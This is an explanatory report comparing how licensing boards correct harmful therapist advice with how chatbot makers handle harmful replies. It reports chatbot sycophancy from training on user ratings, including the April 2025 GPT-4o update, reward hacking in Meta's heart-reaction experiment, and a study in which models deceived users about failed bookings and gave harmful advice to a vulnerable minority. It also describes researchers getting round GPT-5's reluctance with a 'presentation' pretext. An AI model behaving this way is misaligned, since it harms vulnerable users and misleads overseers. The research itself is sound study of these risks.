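# Correcting harmful advice from AI chatbots through feedback, review and licensing

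## How professions correct harmful advice, and what chatbots lack

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have asked a doctor or therapist, such as whether a symptom is serious, whether to stop taking a drug, or what to do about thoughts of suicide. Some use general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are not health-care products. Others use companion chatbots like Replika and Character.AI, which companies build for ongoing personal relationships or role-play. Any of these chatbots can give a treatment-like response, meaning one that assesses, diagnoses, counsels or recommends treatment as a clinician would.

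Some treatment-like responses from chatbots do harm, as does some advice from human clinicians. The health professions have spent more than a century building institutions to deal with harmful advice, including licensing boards, malpractice law and review by colleagues. The equivalents for chatbots are new, partial or missing. The practical question is who finds out when a chatbot gives someone bad advice, and who can stop it.

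Correcting an adviser, whether human or software, takes four steps, together called the correction loop. Someone must notice the harm and then judge that the advice was wrong, because people also come to harm after good advice. Someone with the power to change how the adviser behaves must do so, and someone must later check that the change lasted. Correction fails if any step is missing. If nobody with authority reads users' complaints, the process stops after the harm is noticed. A company that rewrites its chatbot's instructions without testing the result has skipped the final step.

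### A complaint against a psychologist

In the United States, licensing boards do much of the work of correcting harmful professional advice. These public bodies admit people to a profession, hear complaints about them and can suspend or revoke their licences. California's boards publish a good deal about how they operate, so the progress of a complaint there is easy to trace.

Suppose a patient complains that a psychologist ignored them in a crisis. According to California's *Board of Psychology Newsletter*, board staff first ask whether the board has authority over the matter and whether the conduct, if it happened, would break the state's psychology laws. If not, they close the complaint. Otherwise they may collect records, interview witnesses and consult an expert. The early stage typically takes three to six months. Once the investigation is largely complete, a lawyer decides whether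 the evidence would support discipline.

A case that is still open after these steps goes to the state Attorney General's office, whose lawyers file an accusation, the formal statement of charges. The California Attorney General's *Annual Report on Accusations Prosecuted for Department of Consumer Affairs Client Agencies* (2026) describes the rest of the process. The psychologist has fifteen days to file a notice of defence. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and proposes a decision, which the board can adopt, soften, toughen or reject. The psychologist can then ask a court to review the outcome. Across the 36 agencies that the office represents, 55 percent of the cases it concluded in fiscal year 2024–25 ended in a settlement and only 12 percent in a hearing. The Board of Psychology expects a full case to take between twelve and thirty-six months from complaint to final decision.

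The board must prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence to a reasonable certainty". This is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil lawsuits, and the board says it applies because discipline can damage a career and a livelihood. *Agenda Item 12 Enforcement Committee Report* (Phillips, 2026) gives the lower standard. Phillips manages the board's enforcement programme, but the Attorney General's office, which has to prove the cases, agrees that the higher standard applies.

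In an October 2025 case, the board found that a psychologist in Lodi, who was treating a minor, had failed to respond when the patient was in crisis, relied on an untrained answering service, and mishandled the end of treatment and the referral. The board issued a public letter of reproval, a formal reprimand, and left the licence in place. It also ordered the psychologist to take a law and ethics course within a year, complete at least 24 more hours of coursework on these failings, and pay $34,428.80 towards the cost of the case.

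In more serious cases the board often revokes a licence but postpones the revocation while the psychologist practises under probation. Phillips counted this result in about a third of the board's formal outcomes over ten years. In another third the psychologist surrendered the licence, and 9 percent ended in outright revocation. In the same month as the Lodi case, another psychologist received three years' probation for letting a patient complete standardised tests unsupervised and then relying on the results. The terms include monitoring of the practice, quarterly reports and sixteen hours a year of coursework in test security, and a breach can bring the postponed revocation into force. Probation lets the board check that a change has held because the same person is still there to be monitored.

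Anyone can look up a Californian licence online and see its disciplinary history. In May 2026 the board's enforcement committee considered removing letters of reproval from public view after ten years, as the state's medical board does, but decided against it. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by Oshel and Steinbrook for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes the National Practitioner Data Bank, a national record that patients cannot search. Since 1990 licensing boards and hospitals have had to report certain disciplinary actions to it. Hospitals must consult it when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years after that.

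None of this compensates the patient. Patients who want compensation can sue for malpractice, and the board refers them to a private lawyer. To win, they generally have to show that the clinician fell below the professional standard of care and that this caused their injury. Insurers must report every malpractice payment to the data bank, where boards and hospitals can find it.

### Review by colleagues

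A complaint depends on a patient recognising bad care and being willing to report it. Colleagues can often notice it sooner. In peer review, clinicians in the same field examine a colleague's cases, and a hospital can limit what a doctor does there based on what they find. Trainees are supervised more closely. California requires psychology trainees to receive supervision for a tenth of their working week, including at least one hour face to face with their main supervisor.

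Employers also report to the boards, but a board may not reach the employer's conclusion. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Statistical Report on 805 Reports* for 2025 includes a case in which a county mental health service dismissed an associate clinical social worker. The board closed the case for lack of evidence.

Hospitals also hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians review deaths and complications and ask what they should do differently. The practice began about a century ago with a focus on surgical outcomes and errors (Churchill, Murphy and Smith, 2020, *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*). Some hospitals have since used it to address patient safety more broadly. Staff can review a case without a complaint, and they may conclude that a handover between shifts failed even though no individual did anything wrong.

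There is little evidence that morbidity and mortality conferences make patients safer. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) reports that there is no agreed best format, partly because researchers lack objective outcome measures for comparing formats. *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) adds that single-discipline meetings are still the norm, although safety around an operation depends on teams and systems as well as individuals.

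### How rarely boards discipline

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers and professional counsellors. Beaver, Hall and Castleberry (2026), in *Enforcement Update*, report that the board received 3,050 complaints in the fiscal year to June 2026, up from 1,888 three years earlier. Staff closed 1,039 complaints without an investigation and 1,710 after one. They issued 18 citations and sent 19 complaints to the Attorney General, about one for every 160 received. The board also received 956 criminal conviction cases and referred 95, though some of those concerned applicants who did not yet hold a licence. A patient's account of damaging advice is evidently much harder to turn into a case than a court record.

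Other counts show a similar pattern. In 2024–25 the Attorney General's office filed 57 accusations for the same board, which oversees about 126,000 licensees, and 19 for the Board of Psychology, which oversees about 22,400 licences and registrations. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, which keeps a shared record of discipline against psychologists, counted 158 actions in 2025, including 12 revocations and 22 suspensions (ASPPB, 2026). Negligence and sexual misconduct were the most common reasons.

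Oshel and Steinbrook calculated that medical boards took 0.81 serious disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 physicians between 2021 and 2023. They counted revocations, suspensions and other limits on a doctor's practice, but not probation. Ohio's board took 1.82 such actions per 1,000 physicians, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors are eleven times worse in Ohio, and they attribute the gap to differences between the boards. That seems a fair inference, though they did not test whether the higher rate of discipline makes patients in Ohio safer.

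Therapy boards differ too. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board (2026) reviewed 156 cases in the fiscal year up to May 2026 and recorded five revocations and ten suspensions, a far higher share than in California, although the two boards may count cases differently.

Workload is part of the explanation. Phillips reported that the Board of Psychology had between two and five analysts for more than 10,804 complaints over ten years, and that each analyst usually carries 120 to 160 open cases. He said about 40 percent of complainants did not cooperate. Only 0.6 percent of 501 anonymous complaints ended in enforcement. With some exceptions, the board must also file charges within three years of learning about the conduct and within seven years of the conduct itself, and 131 cases ran out of time. Routine upkeep of skills is also patchy. When the Board of Behavioral Sciences audited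 continuing education, between 37 and 49 percent of the licensees it checked failed, depending on the type of licence.

A low number of disciplinary actions does not prove that boards fail. Many complaints fall outside their powers or have little merit, and the threat of losing a licence may keep some therapists careful in ways the statistics don't record. Still, the process for therapists is slow and seldom ends in discipline, and proposals to use licensing as the model for chatbots should take that into account.

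### The Brown University study

Chatbots make many of the mistakes that bring therapists before a board. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot behaviour with professional codes such as the American Psychological Association's. The team, led by computer scientists at Brown University, spent eighteen months observing seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment in which patients learn to question and change unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors wrote prompts, or standing instructions, that told various chatbots to act as CBT therapists. They played the client in 110 sessions with the chatbots and met weekly to discuss how the chatbots had behaved.

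Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. To make these, the researchers took public transcripts of real counselling conversations, gave a chatbot the dialogue up to something the client had written, and had it produce the counsellor's next reply. From the psychologists' reviews and the counsellors' discussions, Iftikhar and colleagues drew up a list of 15 ethical risks in five groups:

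- Lack of contextual adaptation: the chatbots gave stock CBT advice that ignored the client's culture or circumstances.
- Poor therapeutic collaboration: they lectured, imposed solutions and endorsed harmful beliefs. One client believed that her father wished she had never been born, and the chatbot reinforced the belief where a CBT therapist would have questioned it.
- Deceptive empathy: phrases like "I understand" implied a listener with feelings.
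- Unfair discrimination: one counsellor found that messages about a female abuser often triggered a warning about the platform's terms, while a message about a male abuser did not.
- Lack of safety and crisis management: one chatbot answered a lonely, depressed client with a refusal to help and a suggestion to talk to a professional or a trusted person. It gave no crisis line.

The peer counsellors could spot a bad reply and steer the chatbot away from it because they knew what good care looks like. A distressed user without that training may mistake the same reply for good care, and then nobody notices the harm.

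Human therapists can fail in the same ways, Iftikhar acknowledged in *New study* (2025), Brown University's announcement of the results. The difference, she said, was accountability. Therapists answer to governing boards and can face malpractice claims, but "when LLM counselors make these violations, there are no established regulatory frameworks". (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) She slightly overstated the gap, since Illinois had already barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own. But boards were still working out their role in 2026. In May the California psychology board's enforcement committee concluded that its staff needed training on AI. In September the state's governor vetoed a bill on AI in therapy, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026).

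Iftikhar and colleagues showed that these failures occur but did not measure how often. They drew on a single CBT platform and three psychologists in one country. No patients took part, and the simulated clients' words came from old transcripts, so the clients never reacted to what the chatbot wrote. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3. Their makers have since released much newer ones, so the list of risks can guide tests of current chatbots but does not prove that they have the same failures. The point about accountability does not depend on the model version. Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist outside the team, observed that a group of clinical experts needed more than a year to demonstrate these risks. Companies often replace a model sooner than that.

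### How a chatbot differs from a practitioner

A large language model is a large set of numbers. A company adjusts them by training the model on huge amounts of text, and then on examples and ratings of good replies, until it produces fluent and mostly useful answers. After release, the numbers normally stay fixed. The chatbot people use is a product built around the model, with standing instructions that users do not see, filters, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations.

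A therapist who learns that some advice did damage can change what they tell the next client. A chatbot user who objects may get an apology and a better answer, but the objection doesn't change the model, so the next person with the same problem is likely to encounter the same behaviour. To correct it, the company has to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, add a filter or withdraw the product.

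One model can serve millions of people and repeat the same bad advice whenever a similar situation comes up, so it can harm far more people than a single therapist could. Each user sees only their own conversations, and no colleague or supervisor sits in on them. Usually only the company that runs the product can spot a pattern, and it has to look for one.

A change to a chatbot also reaches all its users at once. Iftikhar and colleagues recount how the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot and suspended it five days later, after it had encouraged unhealthy eating. No licensing board acts that quickly. But a bad update spreads just as fast, and new versions replace old ones within months, so a thirty-six-month disciplinary case could easily outlast the model it concerned. A reprimand stays with a psychologist from one job to the next,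 whereas a fault that engineers have removed from one version of a model may return in a later one, so someone has to check for it again at each release.

Licensing is designed for identifiable people in known places. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that a US therapist who works remotely needs credentials valid in both the therapist's and the client's locations. With a chatbot, responsibility may lie with the company that trained the model, the company that built an app on it, or a user who wrote the chatbot's character. According to Brown University, many consumer mental health chatbots are general models with added prompts. The maker of such an app can rewrite the prompt but usually cannot retrain the model, and the company that can may never see the conversation that went wrong.

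Character.AI adds a third party, the user who writes a character for others to talk to. Iftikhar and colleagues describe one character, named THERAPIST, that claimed to be a licensed clinical professional counsellor. A small notice at the bottom of the page contained an instruction to treat everything the character said as fiction. The character had been in more than 40.1 million conversations, and it had no licence that a board could suspend. Iftikhar and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require certification for any AI system that a company markets for mental health, including characters like this one.

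## User ratings as a training signal

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and other chatbots have similar buttons. A rating resembles a simple patient complaint because it comes from the person who received the advice. But a licensing board investigates a complaint before it acts, whereas developers collect ratings in bulk. Training on those ratings can make a model more or less likely to give a certain kind of reply without anyone checking whether the users were right.

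Training on user ratings changes how chatbots behave. The main worry is that people tend to reward agreement, so this training can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. Sycophancy matters most when someone asks about medication or suicidal thoughts and needs to hear something unwelcome.

### How a rating changes a model

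OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to ChatGPT. The model first trains on text and example replies, then goes through reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces replies to a prompt, and software rates each reply using several scores called reward signals. These cover whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts. The software then adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and others less likely, and repeats the process with more prompts.

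Users rate only the replies they have seen, so a reply produced during training has no rating. One solution is to train a second model to predict the rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI. The researchers assembled a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart emoji from the user, trained a small model to estimate the chance that a given reply would get one, and used that estimate as a reward signal. In ordinary use only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the reactions of a few users influenced how the chatbot would answer everyone.

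An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user tells a chatbot they feel better and have decided to stop taking their antidepressant. A candid reply warns against stopping suddenly and suggests calling the prescriber. A flattering reply congratulates the user on trusting their instincts. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

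If ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, the candid reply wins 0.74 to 0.58. At 60 percent, the flattering reply wins 0.74 to 0.62. If the weight on ratings is *w*, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 3/7, so the flattering reply wins when ratings carry more than about 43 percent of the weight.

The flattering reply can also come out ahead without any increase in the weight on ratings. Suppose the main signal has 50 percent of the weight, ratings have 30 percent, and a third signal that scores both replies equally has 20 percent. The candid reply scores 0.03 higher overall. If engineers then move 15 percentage points from the main signal to the third one, the flattering reply scores 0.015 higher. OpenAI later suspected that something similar had happened to ChatGPT.

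### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had offered the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had updated it several times. The April 2025 update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user feedback had probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals or compare the update with a version trained without the new signal, so outsiders cannot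 tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

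OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. The new version did well, but the test was a weak check for sycophancy because the results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn better ratings could therefore pass by flattering people.

Some of the staff who test models by talking to them said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

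Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the *Times*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but managers overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This suggests that the decision rested on continued use as well as on whether people said they liked the replies, although people can keep returning to an adviser who harms them.

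The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early use and other signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions in ways it had not intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began replacing the new version with an earlier one, a process that took about 24 hours.

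User feedback therefore helped cause the fault, then helped reveal it within days. In training, software turned ratings into scores and adjusted the model to raise them. After the release, staff considered the feedback alongside other evidence and compared the model's behaviour with what they wanted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI thanked the users who had spoken up.

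There had been warnings before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

Returning to an older version did not guarantee an end to sycophancy either. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as it stood in November 2024. They easily found online posts about personal disputes where readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o took the writer's side, and they used four of them in an experiment. OpenAI did not say exactly which version it restored, but the fault clearly existed in some form before April.

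OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had said it was revising how it used feedback, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not explain how it would measure this, and it did not promise to stop training on ratings. Judging whether the changes worked requires later tests, such as comparisons of GPT-4o with GPT-5.

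Willison (2025), a software developer, argued in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, that the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the human testers. Willison was also surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. OpenAI's two statements leave this unclear. In the first, the company describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, while in the second it calls the signal an addition in the April update.

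### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta's experiment gives a better idea of what ratings alone can do, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same model and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both based on trained annotators' judgments. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

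| Version | Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28 percent, but only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Even so, training for hearts noticeably changed the model, making its tone more positive and bubbly and lowering its helpfulness and safety scores. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are also the conversations where a treatment-like response is most likely to go unnoticed.

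The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by producing something associated with good ratings, without getting better at its task. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. After training, the model sometimes said goodbye for no reason. It answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Asking fewer questions would be a serious flaw in a conversation about suicide, where a clinician has to ask questions to find out how much danger the person is in.

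The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the training examples responsible, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety signal to compensate. The model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and users who don't know that a dosage is wrong have no reason to withhold a heart.

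### Training on simulated users

Meta reported averages across its users, which could hide serious harm to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied that risk with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, which were language models prompted to rate its replies. The researchers trained it on the positive and negative ratings and repeated the process with the updated model.

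They used four settings:

- Therapy talk: users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do.
- Booking assistance: the model tried to book travel and the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error.
- Action advice: users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- Political questions: users rewarded agreement with their views.

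Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy conversations, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues got similar results with the Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the first model.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users were described as independent and rated sound advice more highly. A minority, as small as 2 percent, seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. The trained model gave harmful replies to the minority and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not directly call the minority gullible, because the conversation contained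 enough other clues.

An average rating would not reveal this. Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot's advice out of ten. All receive sound advice, which 980 people rate 8. The other 20 wanted encouragement and rate it 4, so the average is 7.92. If the chatbot then encourages those 20 to do what they had in mind and they rate it 10, the average rises to 8.04, even though 20 people are now getting dangerous advice.

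Expert ratings would be of limited help. If 2 percent of users received dangerous advice, and a clinician rated that advice 0 and the sound advice 8, the average would be 7.84 instead of 8. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none from the affected group. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2 percent of that is 10 million. However, the researchers chose the 2 percent figure, and it is not an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable in this way.

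Standard tests missed the problem too. When 2 percent of the therapy-talk users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored no worse on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training. Those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved scores on the public tests. A developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was solved. Then they used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

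It is uncertain how far these results apply to real products. The researchers decided what each kind of user would reward, and each therapy-talk conversation was a single exchange. They called the action-advice setup unrealistic. The model was small by 2024 standards, and ratings were its only reward in the main experiments, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined ratings with other signals. Because of the cost and the ethical problems, the researchers did not train on real people's ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it does.

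Meta's experiment with real users produced milder changes, which is somewhat reassuring. But Han and colleagues did not test whether a vulnerable minority received different advice, so their results don't rule this out. Chatbots also have increasing access to information about their users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who scores its replies, but it can get a good deal about a user from the conversation, and more if it has a memory of earlier ones.

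### Do users prefer agreeable advice?

These risks depend on what people reward. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published their study in *Science* under the same title as its 2025 preprint. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, disputes and descriptions of harmful conduct. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When readers of an online forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

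The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and other participants' actions as unreasonable and unacceptable. Those with the agreeable version rated its replies about 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They also became surer they had been right, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends.

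Participants often described the sycophantic version as objective, fair or honest. This is a problem for any rating system, because people are unlikely to mark down flattery they take for an impartial opinion. But the comparison probably exaggerates the general preference for sycophancy, because the alternative condemned what participants had done, and some may simply have disliked being told off. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version.

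In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Of the participants, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic chatbot, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

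The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who used a sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful, and felt better after them, than participants who used a neutral one. But over that period they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small, but ratings given at the end of each conversation would have favored the sycophantic chatbot.

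Making an already agreeable chatbot more sycophantic seems to gain it little extra approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to an objective version, told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one.

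In a separate study, 200 people each discussed public policy with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one, and people also trusted the objective version less. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. If tone was the problem, developers might be able to make candid advice more popular without making it less candid.

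*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found signs that extra sycophancy can even put people off. In the study, 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and sharing money, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one prompted to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers put the same questions to 102 other models, all gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

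They also found that the ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, moved people with opposite initial views closer together. Beforehand, 82 percent of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push them apart. So sycophantic advice can still contain useful information, and it may do less harm in a decision about money than in a quarrel or a mental health crisis. None of these studies tested patients seeking treatment.

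Together, the results suggest that users mostly prefer chatbots about as agreeable as the ones they already have. Ratings make sycophancy harder to reduce, though they may not keep increasing it. A developer who corrects an overly agreeable model should expect its ratings to fall, even if its advice has improved.

### The case for using ratings

Ratings still have advantages over other sources of feedback. They cost developers almost nothing, while expert reviewers are expensive. They arrive quickly and cover the questions people really ask. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators, who follow a company's guidelines, may not share the priorities of everyday users. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and it can point to advice that was confusing, irrelevant or insulting in ways that no test designer anticipated.

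User ratings can also help predict how people will react to a new model. Across ten versions of Meta's model, the average predicted heart score closely matched the change in real hearts after release, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week. This is valuable information for a company, but continued use does not show that the advice was good for anyone. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen new versions only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone.

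They also suggest that a developer could require a reply to reach a high helpfulness score before its predicted hearts count, instead of adding the scores together. Flattery could then no longer make up for poor advice, as long as the advice received a low helpfulness score. Meta had not yet tried this.

Asking users better questions might also help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people to rate uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement in a chatbot's replies. Their ratings were more than two standard deviations higher for chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic than for those designed to be less so. People can apparently recognise flattery when asked about it, but a thumbs-up button records only whether they liked the reply. Developers could also ask some users days or weeks later how the advice had worked out, which would come closer to the long-term satisfaction that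 OpenAI said it wanted to measure.

It is safer to use ratings to find conversations that need attention than to treat them as a score to maximise. Even then, they miss some of the harm, because a user who is grateful for dangerous advice will not leave a thumbs-down. One user may give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that refused to help them starve themselves, and another may give one to a chatbot that ignored a suicidal message. Someone who knows what good care involves has to read the conversations to tell the two ratings apart.

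## Complaints to companies and incident reports

A company learns more from a complaint than from a thumbs-down because the user names a harm, such as a reply that encouraged them to stop eating. The user also expects an answer. A licensing board rules on complaints about psychologists, but a chatbot company usually decides for itself whether a reply was at fault, and often whether to answer the complaint.

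People can also report harm outside the company, such as to a public database, a support group or, in a few cases, a government authority. Outsiders who collect many reports may spot a pattern that no single user could see, but they seldom have the full conversations, and most cannot make a company change anything.

### Reporting a reply in ChatGPT

OpenAI tells users who want to complain about a ChatGPT reply to tap the thumbs-down under it, tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. A user who stops after the first tap has left only a rating. OpenAI also has a web form for reporting replies, whole conversations and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share.

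Both routes are meant for material that may break the law or OpenAI's terms of use, and bad health advice may do neither. If ChatGPT wrongly tells someone to halve the dose of a heart drug, it is hard to say which law or term the reply has broken, since the terms are mostly rules for users. A medical board could discipline a doctor for negligence over the same advice.

Automated tools and staff may then review the report. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, that it aims to review reports as quickly as possible, but it sets no deadline. It says it will tell people, "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the process, for example by sending clearly unfounded reports.

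The enforcement actions on OpenAI's list include closing or limiting accounts, warning users, blocking search results, hiding GPTs and stopping people from sharing content. These actions make sense when a user has posted something harmful, but when ChatGPT wrote it, there is no user to ban, and disabling a shared link does not stop the model from giving other people the same advice. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, has a similar list, and neither list includes retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

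Reports can still affect later replies. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and may add filters so that ChatGPT does not rely on unreliable sources. Such filters could help when a dangerous claim came from a bad website, but not when the model produced it without drawing on one. Companies can also use feedback in bulk to train models. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used feedback on false answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. The people who sent that feedback could not tell whether their own contributions had made a difference.

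### Twenty reports from a simulated teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested OpenAI's web form in September 2025 and described its method in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Researchers set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They sometimes got around the model's reluctance to answer by saying the material was for a presentation.

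The next day they picked the 20 replies they considered most harmful and reported each one separately, using the form's categories for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI answered once, after seven days. It did not say which of the 20 reports it was answering, address the harmful reply, or offer next steps or a way to take the matter further.

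The test shows that someone using a child's account could report serious material and get almost no response. It is weak evidence about how often OpenAI answers people in general, because all the reports came from one account on one day and staff may have handled them as a batch. Even if OpenAI had handled each report independently, one answer to 20 reports would be consistent with a true response rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25 percent.

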